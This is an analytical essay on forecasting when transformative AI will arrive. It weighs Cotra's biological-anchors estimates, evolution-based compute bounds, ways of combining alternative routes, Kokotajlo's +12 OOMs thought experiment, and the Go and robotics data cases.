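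### Cotra's central estimate and Karnofsky's bounds

Cotra applies the argument to dates. She reasons that by the time developers can afford to build transformative AI by the route whose cost she estimated, somebody will plausibly have built it through "that route or any cheaper route". The cheaper route could be a kind of AI unrelated to today's machine learning, or a collection of separate technologies that together transform the economy. This alone would make her probabilities too low. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes her at length on why she still treats them as a rough central estimate.

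This is partly because she has already allowed for other routes. The path she describes under each hypothesis often depends on several specific conditions at once, so she uses it to represent a broad range of unknown methods of similar difficulty. She also thinks that other distortions push her probabilities up, and Karnofsky adds that she adjusts for the burden of proof on anyone who predicts such a large change. She admits that she weighs all this together in her head, though a more principled analysis would handle each consideration separately. Some of her technical advisers thought her probabilities were too low.

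In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky sets aside Cotra's central estimate. He thinks developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI through the brute-force training run whose cost Cotra estimated. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work, with no single decisive run. Cotra's framework omits obvious factors, unlike a climate model, which combines a best guess for every major factor into one predicted temperature. He still finds the framework useful for ruling out extreme answers.

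| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs that anyone can imagine needing, using models ten times the size of a human brain. They would also have had 40 years to remove other obstacles. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have done. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He usually takes that phrase to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because of the burden of proof.

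The upper-bound argument supports only the low ends of these ranges, because w × F(x) is a minimum. The 50% ceiling for 2036 needs other support, and Karnofsky gives three reasons for it. Long-horizon tasks might take more compute than anyone could buy by then, 15 years might be too short to assemble the training data and environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time. The third reason is in tension with the upper-bound argument, which is appealing because it allows for cheaper routes that may appear without warning.

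### Whether the route works

In a passage quoted in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), Cotra says she thinks researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using 2020 algorithms, as much data as they liked, and an amount of compute somewhere between a human lifetime's and evolution's. She adds that her forecasting model is not a useful tool for anyone who gives this a small probability, which means that, in the notation above, she needs w to be high.

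In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation provides at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he considers "not only tentative but probably false". He expected that if developers scaled up the exact GPT architecture to the size Cotra calculates for a brain and trained it with the techniques of 2021, it would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it might perform as well as GPT-4 would, but not much better. He also thought the first AGI might contain large components that are not neural networks, in which case Cotra's parameter counts would not apply to it.

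The imaginary Open Philanthropy then points out an inconsistency. Yudkowsky has also been saying that the forecast is predictably too late, because somebody will find a better method. If the route it assumes would work, the estimate is a soft upper bound and probably too high, as he says. If that route would not work, the estimate is neither a bound nor predictably too high. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims. He says that we can learn very little about arrival times from the biological estimate, and that his own view of AI separately suggests Cotra's dates are too late.

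Karnofsky doesn't think the exact GPT architecture would produce transformative AI either, but he thinks something not too far from it is a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. For this looser route, Yudkowsky's "tentative but probably false" becomes "tentative and probably true". The looser route is more likely to work than the exact architecture, which may well fail, so w goes up. But F gets wider, because a forecaster can't calculate the looser route's cost nearly as precisely as the exact architecture's.

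History partly supports the doubters. Yudkowsky recalls that before deep learning, researchers had no standard way to get better results by spending much more compute. Wider networks helped little, and researchers couldn't get deeper ones to train. The winning entry for a 2007 film-recommendation prize averaged the predictions of 107 models because one much larger model would not have done better. A forecaster in 2007 who estimated the cost of human-level AI as the cost of a giant version of one of those models would have priced an approach that didn't lead there.

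The doubters were wrong about GPT-style models. Later models in the same line far surpassed GPT-3 and GPT-4, and OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks that would take a person hours. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective credits Cotra with getting scaling right, and finds that her contemporaries were mostly wrong where they challenged her assumptions.

Developers have changed the 2021 recipe and now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, so Yudkowsky's claim about the exact architecture was never cleanly tested. That matters little for the upper bound. He had warned that even a modest improvement within deep learning could make Cotra's calculation obsolete, but an upper bound still holds if an improvement lowers the cost, and this one would have failed only if progress had stalled. This doesn't prove that the route leads to transformative AI, but w for Karnofsky's looser version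 should be much higher now than it was in 2021.

### Whether the estimate counts every input

The C in the argument is the full cost, but most published estimates cover only compute, and often only the compute for the final training run. Suppose the bridge engineers also need trial runs that cost twice as much as the final one, and a million hours of footage that people label at $80 an hour. The bound on the total is then about $3.1 billion, even though the estimate for the final run was exactly right.

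Some inputs are harder to buy. Karnofsky lists hiring researchers, running experiments and, perhaps most importantly, finding a way to let the model make a huge number of attempts at the key task. He says this last step may prove prohibitively difficult. Cotra's commitment above assumes unlimited data. Barnett and Besiroglu's imitation bound likewise describes a training run that would need more human text than exists.

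An estimate can be an upper bound in dollars without being one in FLOP, because developers choose the route that is cheapest overall, and that route may use more compute than the one the forecaster priced. If labeled footage is scarce, the bridge engineers might spend heavily on computer-generated bridges with known cracks. Their total cost would still be below the bound, but their compute use could be well above the original estimate.

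Moravec's forecast is the best-known case in which the estimated compute became available but human-level AI did not follow. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's speed by the date he had projected. His figure was at the bottom of Carlsmith's later range, so it may have been roughly right about the compute needed to run a human-level program, but it did not include what was needed to develop one.

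Yudkowsky separates the problem into the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build AI, and the computing power that AI would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could chart only the first. In the dialogue, a fictional Moravec defends his date by pointing out that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move it by only about seven years. That margin covers mistakes about hardware but not the years of research between having the hardware and knowing what to run on it.

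### Evolution as the test case

Even an estimate that counts the right things can be too low, and the estimate for evolution shows how hard that is to rule out. The evolution estimate seems like the safest upper bound because evolution did produce human intelligence. If engineers can search for intelligent designs at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they should need no more computation than evolution used.

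Cotra's calculation has two factors. The first neurons appeared between 600 million and a billion years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal with neurons was tiny, so she takes a nematode worm as the average ancestor, running at 10⁴ FLOP/s, with 10²¹ of them alive at once. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* reduces the argument to two conditions, that compute is the main bottleneck and that AI laboratories are not much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. It counts only human-sized brains, at about 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime. A thousand generations of 10,000 individuals, a highly accelerated version of evolution, give a range of 10³¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP. A million generations of a billion individuals, roughly the evolution of mammals,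 give 10³⁹ to 10⁴³ FLOP. Multiplying the inputs gives the bottom of each range, so the ranges err on the high side, which is safer for an upper bound.

#### The cost of an environment

Sempere objected that Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution counted the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Similarly, a rerun of evolution would have to simulate things for the animals to see, eat and flee from, which the Earth provided for real animals. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, adds that the simulation would need bodies to connect the brains to their surroundings, and a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched.

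How much this adds depends on how detailed the simulation must be. Ahuja and Schmidt work out two of Sempere's comparisons. Over a billion years, a computer good enough to run the video game Minecraft could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and hardware for simulating the atmosphere could perform 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but each figure covers a single simulation at a resolution chosen for another purpose.

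A reply to Sempere estimates how detailed a simulated environment could be without changing the total much. The neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so adding 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the environment would be well within the error of the estimate. Spread over the Earth's surface, that provides nearly 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10 m × 10 m square, which is more than Minecraft needs. But if each of the 10²¹ worms requires its own detailed surroundings, at 10¹¹ FLOP/s per worm, the environment takes ten million times as much compute as the brains, and the total rises to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

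Cotra thought the model, rather than its environment, would probably account for most of the computation. Text, images and video take almost no computation to supply, and a video game and the program that plays it use roughly similar amounts. This reasoning is convincing for training neural networks, which learn from such material today, but less so for a rerun of evolution, where the environment did much of the selecting.

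*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further. When one brain learns, its neural activity is what moves it towards intelligence. In evolution, what changes is the DNA, and an animal's neurons affect that only by helping it survive, just as its heart and gut do. A true upper bound would therefore have to simulate everything down to the molecules. At one FLOP per atom per second, 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for the rest of life and its surroundings, and 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The essay prints 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.)

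Any engineer would try something simpler before simulating the atoms in a worm's gut, so 10⁶⁰ FLOP is the estimate for an absurdly compute-intensive version of the route. The version that works with the least compute sets the bound, but nobody has shown that a low-compute version works. A simulation that copies the Earth more faithfully is more likely to succeed but needs more compute, and the 10⁴¹ FLOP version omits most of what was there. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to identify the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence, but gave up after about 15 hours because every cut-off for detail, area or time seemed arbitrary.

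#### An estimate from energy

They turned to a method proposed by Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who later corrected the Chinchilla constants. Erdil starts with the energy the Earth takes in from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At the physical minimum for erasing a bit, calculated at three degrees above absolute zero, that would pay for 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. He then makes several reductions:

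- two or three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five, because real systems fall far short of the physical limit
- two or three, because most of the energy contributed nothing to evolution
- two, because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than the starting assumption

This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical limit with the efficiency of a person, reasoning that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight. They report upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. The method they describe doesn't appear to give those numbers. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, a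 billion years of Erdil's energy budget, or 4 × 10³³ joules, would yield 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times their brain-based bound. Counting only the energy that living things capture would lower the figure, but they describe converting all the energy the Earth absorbed. Their estimate is therefore not a good reason to lower the bound.

Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself did, so even if we knew exactly how much energy evolution used, that figure would not be an upper bound on the energy needed to simulate it.

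#### Whether the Earth was lucky

So far the argument has assumed that a second run of evolution would succeed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that the human case cannot establish this. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who looked back at their own evolution would find that it had succeeded, because nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failures. If the true rate is one planet in N, success takes about N reruns on average, and so about N times as much compute as a single run.

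Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this *observation selection effect*. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which many such observers exist. Easy evolution produces far more observers than hard evolution, so the assumption favors it by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in this example, which almost rules out the hard case. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is no evidence of how likely it was to evolve.

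Other facts about life on Earth are still evidence under the second assumption, particularly abilities that evolved outside the human line, since people could have existed without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use independently, as did crows. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. These cases make it less likely that learning or tool use was the improbable step.

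They cannot rule out luck that all these animals share, such as the appearance of nervous systems, which happened once. They also don't show that the step from a crow's intelligence to a person's is easy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence answers the objection wholly or partly, depending on which assumption is right. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil puts the correction between zero and six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10⁴⁷.

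| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Simplified bio-anchors* | Human-sized brains over 1,000 to 1 million generations | 10³¹ to 10⁴³ |
| Cotra | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |
| Erdil, in Ahuja and Schmidt | The Earth's energy budget, with reductions | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra, with Erdil's largest correction for luck | The same, over repeated attempts | 10⁴⁷ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years, in varying detail | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
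| *Examining Evolution* | Every atom | 10⁶⁰ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate the evolution of nervous systems in a year, though the neuron models they list give a low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and at the rate hardware was then improving, a century would have added about 15 orders of magnitude.

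Shulman and Bostrom also explain why rerunning evolution could take much less compute. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of the selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and large brains were often selected against because they used too much energy. Engineers could avoid all of these inefficiencies, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

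The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP could be far too high or far too low, and no one has a method for weighing these possible errors against each other. It is a reasonable place to put the far end of a distribution as long as some probability remains beyond it, but it is not a reliable upper bound on its own. Cotra leaves room beyond it by reserving 10% for requirements above all her hypotheses.

### From a cost to a date

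A valid upper bound on cost gives an upper bound on the date only if someone pays that cost and there is enough time to do the work. At the 2026 price of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10²³ dollars, around a billion times the world's yearly output. Any date based on this estimate therefore depends on how far prices fall over many decades. *Examining Evolution* reports that, on Cotra's assumptions, the chance of being able to afford the computation reaches 50% only in about 2090. It then stays near 50%, because in her model hardware and algorithms stop improving after roughly half a century.

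Cotra lets spending on one training run grow to 1% of US output, about $200 billion at the level of the early 2020s. *Simplified bio-anchors* considers maximum budgets of $1 billion and $100 billion. The bridge inspection firms will spend at most $10 million, so a valid bound of $1 billion gives no date until the cost has fallen a hundredfold. A government could pay $1 billion now, but would do so only if it had a reason to.

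More money can't always make training faster. Developers can split a training step across many chips, but each step has to wait for the result of the one before. If a model learns to run companies from real results that take a year to arrive, 100 successive rounds of learning take a century, however many companies it runs at once. A simulation avoids the wait only if it is accurate enough. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving evolving programs robot bodies in the real world to save the compute needed to simulate one, and estimate that repeating the important steps of evolution might then take millions of years.

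In passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra expects these problems to bias her estimates in opposite directions for near and distant years. She thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI for years close to the time of writing, such as 2025, because developers with enough compute might still not have had time to arrange datasets, robustness tests or regulatory approval. She thought it underestimated the chance for years as distant as 2075, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different path to transformative AI by then.

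## Reasoning about alternative routes

The cost of one working route is an upper bound on the cost of automating the task. A forecaster who estimates the costs of several routes can lower this bound, but only by combining the estimates correctly. Averaging them, though the obvious method, is often wrong.

### Average or minimum

Suppose three routes have median requirements of 10²⁸, 10³¹ and 10³⁴ FLOP. Each estimate is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so the first route has about a two-thirds chance of requiring between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP. If a developer can use at most 10³⁰ FLOP, the routes individually have an 84%, 31% and 2% chance of staying within that limit.

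The average of those chances is 39%. This is the right answer if the three curves are competing estimates of a single number and exactly one of them is right, with each equally likely. For example, three engineers might disagree about how much compute a particular video network needs. But if the curves describe three separate methods, any of which could do the task, then the task requires only as much compute as the least demanding method. In that case 39% is much too low, because the first method alone has an 84% chance.

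How far the other two methods improve on 84% depends on how the costs are related. If they rise and fall together exactly, the first route is always the cheapest and the answer stays at 84%. If they are independent, the developer fails only when all three turn out too expensive:

1 − (1 − 0.841) × (1 − 0.309) × (1 − 0.023) = 0.89

Both answers assume that every route works at some price. If each has only a 50% chance of ever working, independently of the others, the three chances halve:

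1 − (1 − 0.421) × (1 − 0.154) × (1 − 0.011) = 0.52

| How the routes combine | Chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one estimate is right | 39% | 10³¹ |
| Any route will do, costs rise and fall together | 84% | 10²⁸ |
| Any route will do, costs are independent | 89% | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| As above, but each route has a 50% chance of working | 52% | 7 × 10²⁹ |

All four rows use the same three curves, but their highest and lowest medians differ by a factor of more than 1,000, or about eight years at the rates in the bridge example.

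### Routes that fail together

Correlation makes little difference between the second and third rows because one route needs so much less compute than the others. It matters more when the routes need similar amounts. With a median of 10³¹ for all three, the chance that 10³⁰ would be enough for at least one route is 31% if their compute requirements are perfectly correlated and 67% if they are independent.

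Whether the routes are independent matters most for the chance that any of them works at all. Three independent routes with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. If a single unknown fact decides all three, the chance is 50%, and adding a fourth or fifth route that depends on the same fact doesn't raise it. In the bridge example, the large video network and the small crack detector both learn from footage that engineers have marked up, even though they look like different methods. If engineers can't agree on which cracks need repair, neither network can learn to find them.

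A forecaster can handle this by estimating the shared condition separately. If s is the probability that the condition holds, and wᵢ and Fᵢ(x) are each route's chance of working and of costing at most x once it does, then

P(C ≤ x) = s × [1 − (1 − w₁F₁(x)) × (1 − w₂F₂(x)) × …]

where the routes are independent apart from the shared condition. However many routes go inside the brackets, the answer can't exceed s.

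### What Cotra's weights mean

Cotra averages her six biological hypotheses, which is correct because her weights are already probabilities for the minimum compute needed. Taking the minimum across all six would count the choice of the route that needs the least compute twice.

Cotra reached her weights partly by asking about "this or anything cheaper". She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would be enough, though she could see somebody saying one-third. The four hypotheses that require less compute get 65% of the weight, which leaves 15% for the long horizon itself. Anyone who wants to change her weights has to answer the same question. An easy mistake is to rate each hypothesis by how likely its method is to work. Training on short tasks and training on long ones might both work, in which case the short tasks alone determine the minimum compute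 needed.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to averaging for another reason. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his argument that the frameworks all measure the same thing, so in principle Cotra should multiply their distributions together and rescale the result. This is the standard way to combine independent measurements of one quantity, and it favours values that are not too unlikely under any of them. Multiplying the three curves in the example above keeps the median at 10³¹ but narrows the standard deviation to about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the chance that 10³⁰ is enough drops to 19%.

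Commenters replied that the hypotheses are rivals and need not agree, because a short horizon and a long horizon can't both describe the first transformative model. That seems right, and multiplication would, strangely, make the forecast more confident each time someone added a hypothesis that contradicted the rest. Roodman was less interested in the mechanical calculation than in how the frameworks could be reconciled. He came to favour a single model with two levels, in which ordinary training corresponds to an animal's lifetime and the search for better designs corresponds to evolution, or to research.

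Cotra gives a 10% chance that none of her hypotheses is enough, and assumes that transformative AI then does not arrive this century, which she calls somewhat conservative. Her forecast can therefore never exceed 90%, however cheap compute becomes. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, puts the 2022 tournament's forecasts of prices, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model. In the spreadsheet with those inputs, the chance that no hypothesis is enough falls from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, to allow for the discovery of new methods. Another version, apparently a blank template, sets this chance to zero throughout and gives all six hypotheses equal weight. Removing the 10% and scaling up the rest raises a 45% chance of transformative AI by a given year to 50%, which moves the median forecast to that year.

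### A trillion times more compute

A forecaster can also fix the budget and ask what anyone could build with it. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; an OOM is an order of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines that in 2016 all computers became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind then trains something with 10³⁵ FLOP in place of AlphaStar's 10²³. He asks how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020, and sketches five projects that somebody might try:

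- *OmegaStar* enlarges AlphaStar to about the size of a human brain. It practises 30,000 video games, each for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft, and also learns to predict text, images and video.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* starts with a model of 10¹⁷ parameters that learns from the world's text, audio and video. Layers of calls to the model split large jobs into small ones, an arrangement Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy. The developers run 50,000 bureaucracies, keep the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
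- *Crystal Nights* reruns evolution in a virtual world. The budget is a million times smaller than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution, so the designers take shortcuts: they start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to feed, and hand out food for solving puzzles.
- *Skunkworks* gives each engineering simulation a million times more compute and searches through 1,000 generations of 1,000 designs. NASA has already flown antennas that came out of a small search of this kind.
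- *Neuromorph* scans a brain, fills in what the scan missed with plausible guesses, and runs the result for a simulated year. That takes a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo puts the chance at 90%, and would say 99% if he made no allowance for other people's disagreement or for problems he hasn't thought of. Cotra's median is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, which implies a 50% chance. He calculates that raising only this number in her model to 80% would move her median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

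If the five projects were independent, each would need only a 37% chance of success for the combined chance to reach 90%. But they share several assumptions. OmegaStar and Amp both need large networks to keep improving as they grow. Kokotajlo later put the chance that this improvement levels off within another six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%, and thought that Amp would then probably fail and OmegaStar might too. All five projects also assume that computing power is what researchers lack. As a counterexample for Skunkworks, an aerospace engineer who read the post said that nobody can simulate well how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, because there is hardly any good experimental data. If there is a 30% chance that some shared assumption is false and would make all five projects fail, the combined chance of success can't be above 70%.

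A reviewer of the post liked the question but thought the designs covered inputs and not outcomes. The description of Skunkworks, for example, gives the compute used for the simulations but not what the engineers would invent. The reviewer also saw no way to judge whether the numbers were large enough. The reviewer estimated that somebody could have run a small version of Amp's evolutionary search on GPT-3, with about 1,600 variants and 1,600 generations, for no more than GPT-3 cost to train. Nobody had, and nobody could say whether 1,600 generations was too few or 50,000 was enough. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for each design. He had hoped that critics would explain why particular designs would fail, and he was wary of publishing detailed plans for building AGI. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he denies that the post relies on the intuition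 that a trillion is a lot and says he doesn't have that intuition.

Neuromorph, one of the designs, can be tested cheaply on the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each at Neuromorph's level of detail takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost around $3 in 2021. A critic asked why, at that price, nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo answered that small brains may be harder to simulate per neuron, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and that he wasn't proposing to copy any particular animal. Even at a thousand times the price, the experiment would have cost about $3,000. The lack of a convincing simulated worm doesn't prove that Neuromorph would fail, but it is better evidence than anything in the description of the full-sized version.

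Nobody can run the whole experiment, because 10³⁵ FLOP would cost about $10¹⁷ at 2026 prices, nearly a thousand times the world's yearly output. The coding agents of 2026 look rather like Amp, in that they call tools and hand parts of a job to other copies of the model. They were built with far less compute, since even a $10 billion training run buys only about 10²⁸ FLOP. This makes Kokotajlo's 90% look more reasonable than Cotra's 50%. It doesn't settle Kokotajlo's original question, because he asked about the methods of 2020 and today's agents benefit from six more years of better algorithms.

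### Routes nobody has thought of

All of Kokotajlo's designs were larger versions of known ideas. Yudkowsky, by contrast, says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". Knowledge of how to build AI grows and is seldom lost, and developers look for the cheapest and quickest method, so today's best method is unlikely to still be the best in 20 or 30 years.

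Cotra's model already had a term for better algorithms, which halved the compute requirement every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong way to represent a new method, and he tested it against a past case. If progress were a steady multiplier, a program built with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level using only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. But researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with several layers.

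Astral Codex Ten takes the opposing view that almost any new method is a more efficient way of doing something that was already possible. A computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and every method since then has made the job more efficient. New methods are therefore part of algorithmic progress, which Cotra has already counted. This is true by definition, but the Go record favours Yudkowsky on the separate question of whether a steady rate measured on past improvements helps predict the size of the next one.

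In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky considered a dramatically new approach to AI a distinct possibility, but found it odd to be confident that one would dominate by 2040. He pointed out that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and that neural networks had been among the main contenders for as long as the field had existed. Methods may have changed more often before 2012, but he thought that was probably because they weren't getting far.

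An unknown route has no compute estimate, so the forecaster has to estimate the probability of its discovery instead. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody finds a method cheap enough to use immediately. The chance of a discovery is then 10% within five years and 45% within 30. If the known route has a 50% chance of becoming affordable within those 30 years, the chance that at least one route is affordable by then is 73%, assuming independence. The 2% is invented, and independence is doubtful because a route that is working well attracts money and people who might otherwise have looked for another. Still, the calculation shows why unknown routes change a forecast for the 2050s much more than one for the next five years.

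According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, the new method had not appeared by February 2026. Progress had come from larger training runs and from improvements that researchers could measure as a multiple of compute. Yudkowsky had also given *mixture of experts* as an example of a technique that might change things, although he didn't expect it to. This technique divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input. Many large language models now use it, but it turned out to be a version of the known route that needs less compute.

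The retrospective nevertheless credits Yudkowsky's general argument that Cotra's dates were too late, because either deep learning would pay off quickly or somebody would find a better method before the 2050s. Deep learning did pay off quickly. The argument again depends on the earliest arrival date across all routes, so it doesn't require knowing which route will win. It was also fairly safe, since only a stall of several decades could have refuted it. Fast progress with known methods doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about an unknown route, because that claim applied to a late arrival, and he allowed that AGI in 2025 might use a method some researchers already knew.

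The closest thing to a new route is reasoning at run time. Around 2024, developers began to let models work through a problem at length before answering, and time horizons began to grow faster. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a kink in the trend, too small to be the kind of shift that Yudkowsky had in mind. The networks are of the same kind as before and their basic training is similar, but a developer can now reach the same performance with less training compute and more running compute. The requirement for a task is therefore a set of combinations rather than one number, and the cheapest combination depends on how often the machine will do the task. A smaller model that thinks for a long time suits a proof that mathematicians need once, while more training suits a million customer calls. Kokotajlo's Amp had some of this in 2021, since it spends about as much compute on running the model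 as on training it, whereas Cotra's estimate covers only the training.

### Go: a good date from the wrong route

In 1997, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion by brute-force search, examining about 200 million positions a second as it tried moves, the replies to them, and so on. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. Brute-force search looked hopeless for Go because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts around 150 moves. Searching every line of play would mean examining 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, lines. That number is a valid upper bound on the work needed to play Go well, but it is too high to help forecast when a computer will do so.

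Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was more hopeful. In 2007 he predicted that brute force, combined with ways of skipping unpromising lines, would produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, nine years later. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself, and it used this training to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. DeepMind reported that in its first match against a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match.

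Hsu was right about the date, though not about the method. His forecast held as an upper bound because another route succeeded before the date he gave for brute force. Nobody built the brute-force machine, so nobody knows whether his estimate for that route was accurate. Hut's forecast of a century seems to have mistaken the difficulty of the known route for the difficulty of the task.

A steady trend in efficiency would not have helped either of them. One estimate puts AlphaGo's training at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 340 orders of magnitude below exhaustive search. If the compute required halved every two and a half years, closing that gap would take about 2,800 years. The programs' playing strength was a much better guide. In 2006, programmers began to evaluate positions by playing out thousands of semi-random games from each one. AlphaGo kept a form of this search and added neural networks.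 By 2013, the best program could beat a leading professional who gave it a head start of four stones, so someone who followed these results rather than the compute needed for exhaustive search would have had a few years' warning.

### Robots: four ways to get the data

Data is the scarce input for robots that work with their hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that the text used to train a large language model would take a person about 100,000 years to read, and that robots have nothing comparable to learn from. He expects robots to need even more data than language models, because handling objects is harder than predicting text.

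The most direct route is demonstration. A person steers a robot by remote control and the robot records every movement, so an hour of work gives an hour of data. Taken literally, 100,000 years of data is 876 million hours. Ten thousand operators who each worked 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to record it. At an assumed $30 an hour, their wages would total $26 billion, excluding the cost of the robots. Large technology companies could raise that much. The time required depends more on how many operators are hired than on how difficult the task is, since 100,000 operators could finish in a little over four years for the same total wages.

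| Source of data | How much it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One hour for each hour an operator works | Nothing, but it is slow and expensive |
| Simulation | About 13,000 years in one OpenAI project in 2019 | Accurate friction, contact and soft materials |
| Video | About 30,000 years of footage uploaded to YouTube each year | Forces, grip and exact movements in three dimensions |
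| Robots already at work | As much as the robots that firms buy can record | Robots useful enough to sell in the first place |

Simulation can produce years of training data quickly. The 2019 project collected an eighth of Goldberg's total just to teach a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, and the hand then solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time on a real cube. Goldberg thinks simulation works well for running and acrobatics but poorly for jobs such as plumbing. The figure for video assumes that people upload 500 hours a minute, which adds up to 100,000 years of video in a little over three years. But most of it doesn't show anyone doing manual work, and a video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't record how hard they pushed. Nobody has measured how many hours of video are worth one hour of demonstration, but if the number were 1,000, a year of uploads would supply 30 years of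 useful data.

Goldberg favours the route in the last row. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, and then collect data as the robots work, the way driverless taxis do. He co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots on this plan, so he has a stake in the answer. The data would cost little extra, but it would cover only the jobs that robots can already do.

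A developer can combine routes. A robot can learn what objects look like from video, practise in simulation, and use demonstrations for the rest. If the first two steps reduced the demonstrations to 1% of Goldberg's total, the wage bill would be about $260 million. The cheapest mixture can cost far less than the cheapest single route, so the cost of that route is only an upper bound. All the mixtures still depend on a large network learning, from enough examples, to handle new objects, and more data of any kind won't help if it can't.

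## Turning a requirement into a date

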